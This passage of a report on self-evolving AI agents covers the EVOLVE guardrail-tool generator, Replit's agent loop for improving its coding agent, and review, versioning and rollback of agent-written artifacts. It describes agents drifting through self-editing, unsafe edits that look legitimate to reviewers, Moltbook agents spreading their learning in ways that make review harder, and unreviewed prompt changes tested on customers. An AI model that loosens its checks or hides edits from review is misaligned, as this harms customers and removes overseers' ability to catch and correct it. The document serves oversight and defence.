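1. A model reads the request and the planned actions, names the risk, and decides whether a tool is needed. It can add a new type of risk if none fits.
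2. If so, it writes a Python function that checks for the risk.
3. Another model looks for an existing tool against the same risk and merges the two.
4. The system runs the result in isolation, and an auditor model checks the code for ten common kinds of security flaw. Only tools that pass enter the library.

For the refund agent, such a tool could look up the order and block any refund without a recorded fault.

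Yang and colleagues tested EVOLVE on three benchmarks of safe and unsafe agent behaviour, with four models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of unsafe cases it caught, was between 0.86 and 0.92. It beat four other defences in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model. It also judged the risk correctly in 93.3% of 45 simulated household tasks.

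More than 20% of the new guardrail tools had security flaws of their own. Auditing cut the share from 44.8% to 8.2% among tools that DeepSeek wrote for programming tasks. That drop may overstate the audit's benefit, because the audit and the measurement used the same kind of flaw list and both relied on language models. The audit also looks for insecure code, so it can miss a secure tool that blocks the wrong refunds.

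EVOLVE's benefit came mostly from working out what was dangerous in each new case. Restricting it to a fixed list of risks cut F1 from 0.91 to 0.64. Accumulating tools helped less than the design suggests, as F1 fell only to 0.89 without merging. The experiments tested whether EVOLVE recognises dangerous behaviour, but not whether it stops an agent from drifting over months of self-editing.

### What Replit reports

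Replit's coding agent builds apps from plain-language descriptions. *Closing the Loop* (2026), by the software vendor ZenML, summarizes Replit's own account of using agents to improve the coding agent. The system groups failures from production records, suggests causes, writes a fix and opens a draft pull request, which lets others inspect the change before it is merged. It then tests the fix on ViBench, Replit's benchmark of whether finished apps work, and recommends whether to ship it. The system also records what each run tried, including what failed, so that later runs can avoid repeating failures.

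Engineers choose which failures deserve attention, maintain the evaluations and approve each launch. Replit also runs most changes as A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, because some updates that did well on benchmarks made things worse for users.

In one case, the system detected a small but growing group of sessions in which the agent's working environment failed to start properly. It wrote a patch and a regression test, and engineers approved the change the same day. ZenML reports that user sentiment recovered but gives no figures.

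Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, describes a less supervised process in CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*. He says that an agent reads all the traces every night and proposes prompt changes that go into production as an A/B test, and adds, "That's autonomous now." The two accounts may cover different periods or different kinds of edit. The difference in supervision matters because an A/B test runs on real customers, who would be exposed to unreviewed edits.

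These accounts describe what Replit does but don't show how well it works. ZenML's summary doesn't give the share of proposed fixes that engineers reject, compare the loop with engineers working alone, or explain how Replit withdraws a bad change. Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), a notice for a talk by Replit's head of AI, mentions "compounding overnight gains" but gives no numbers.

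### Review, versions and rollback

Engineers can review the agent's changes because its tools, memory and knowledge are readable, unlike model weights. For example, an engineer who sees the new line "offer a refund early" can question it before it affects any customer.

But reading gets harder as artifacts accumulate, because two harmless ones can be harmful together. A note saying that refunds please customers does little damage until the agent also has a tool that issues refunds without confirmation. A set of n artifacts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 24 artifacts that A-Evolve wrote on AppWorld contain 276 pairs, and a library of 500 tools contains 124,750. Unsafe artifacts can also look legitimate. In Mao and colleagues' study, a language-model judge rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would seem to a reviewer, and most methods scored around 4 out of 5. The Moltbook agents made review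 harder still by saving what they learned in notes, logs, skills, Python code and their core instructions.

It therefore makes sense for people to read every edit that can move money, send data out or loosen a check, and to sample the rest. Every edit should also go through a fixed set of safety tests that the evolver can't change, including harmful requests, similar but harmless ones, and refund requests from customers who aren't owed one. The set needs to be large enough to catch occasional failures. If an edit makes the agent misbehave on 5% of such requests, 20 tests will miss the problem about 36% of the time, and 60 tests about 5% of the time. The results should be compared with those of the seed harness, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

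Version control can restore an old file, but a bad entry may already have spread. If the evolver has turned the refund note into a skill and then into a line in the prompt, deleting the note leaves the skill and the prompt line in place. SafeEvolve keeps a record of each skill's origin, revisions, audits and later results. A log for the whole harness should also link each artifact to the trajectories and artifacts it came from, the model that wrote it, the person who approved it and the tasks that used it. An engineer can then quarantine everything that came from the bad note. Rollback won't recover money the agent has already paid out, but the log will show which customers received it.
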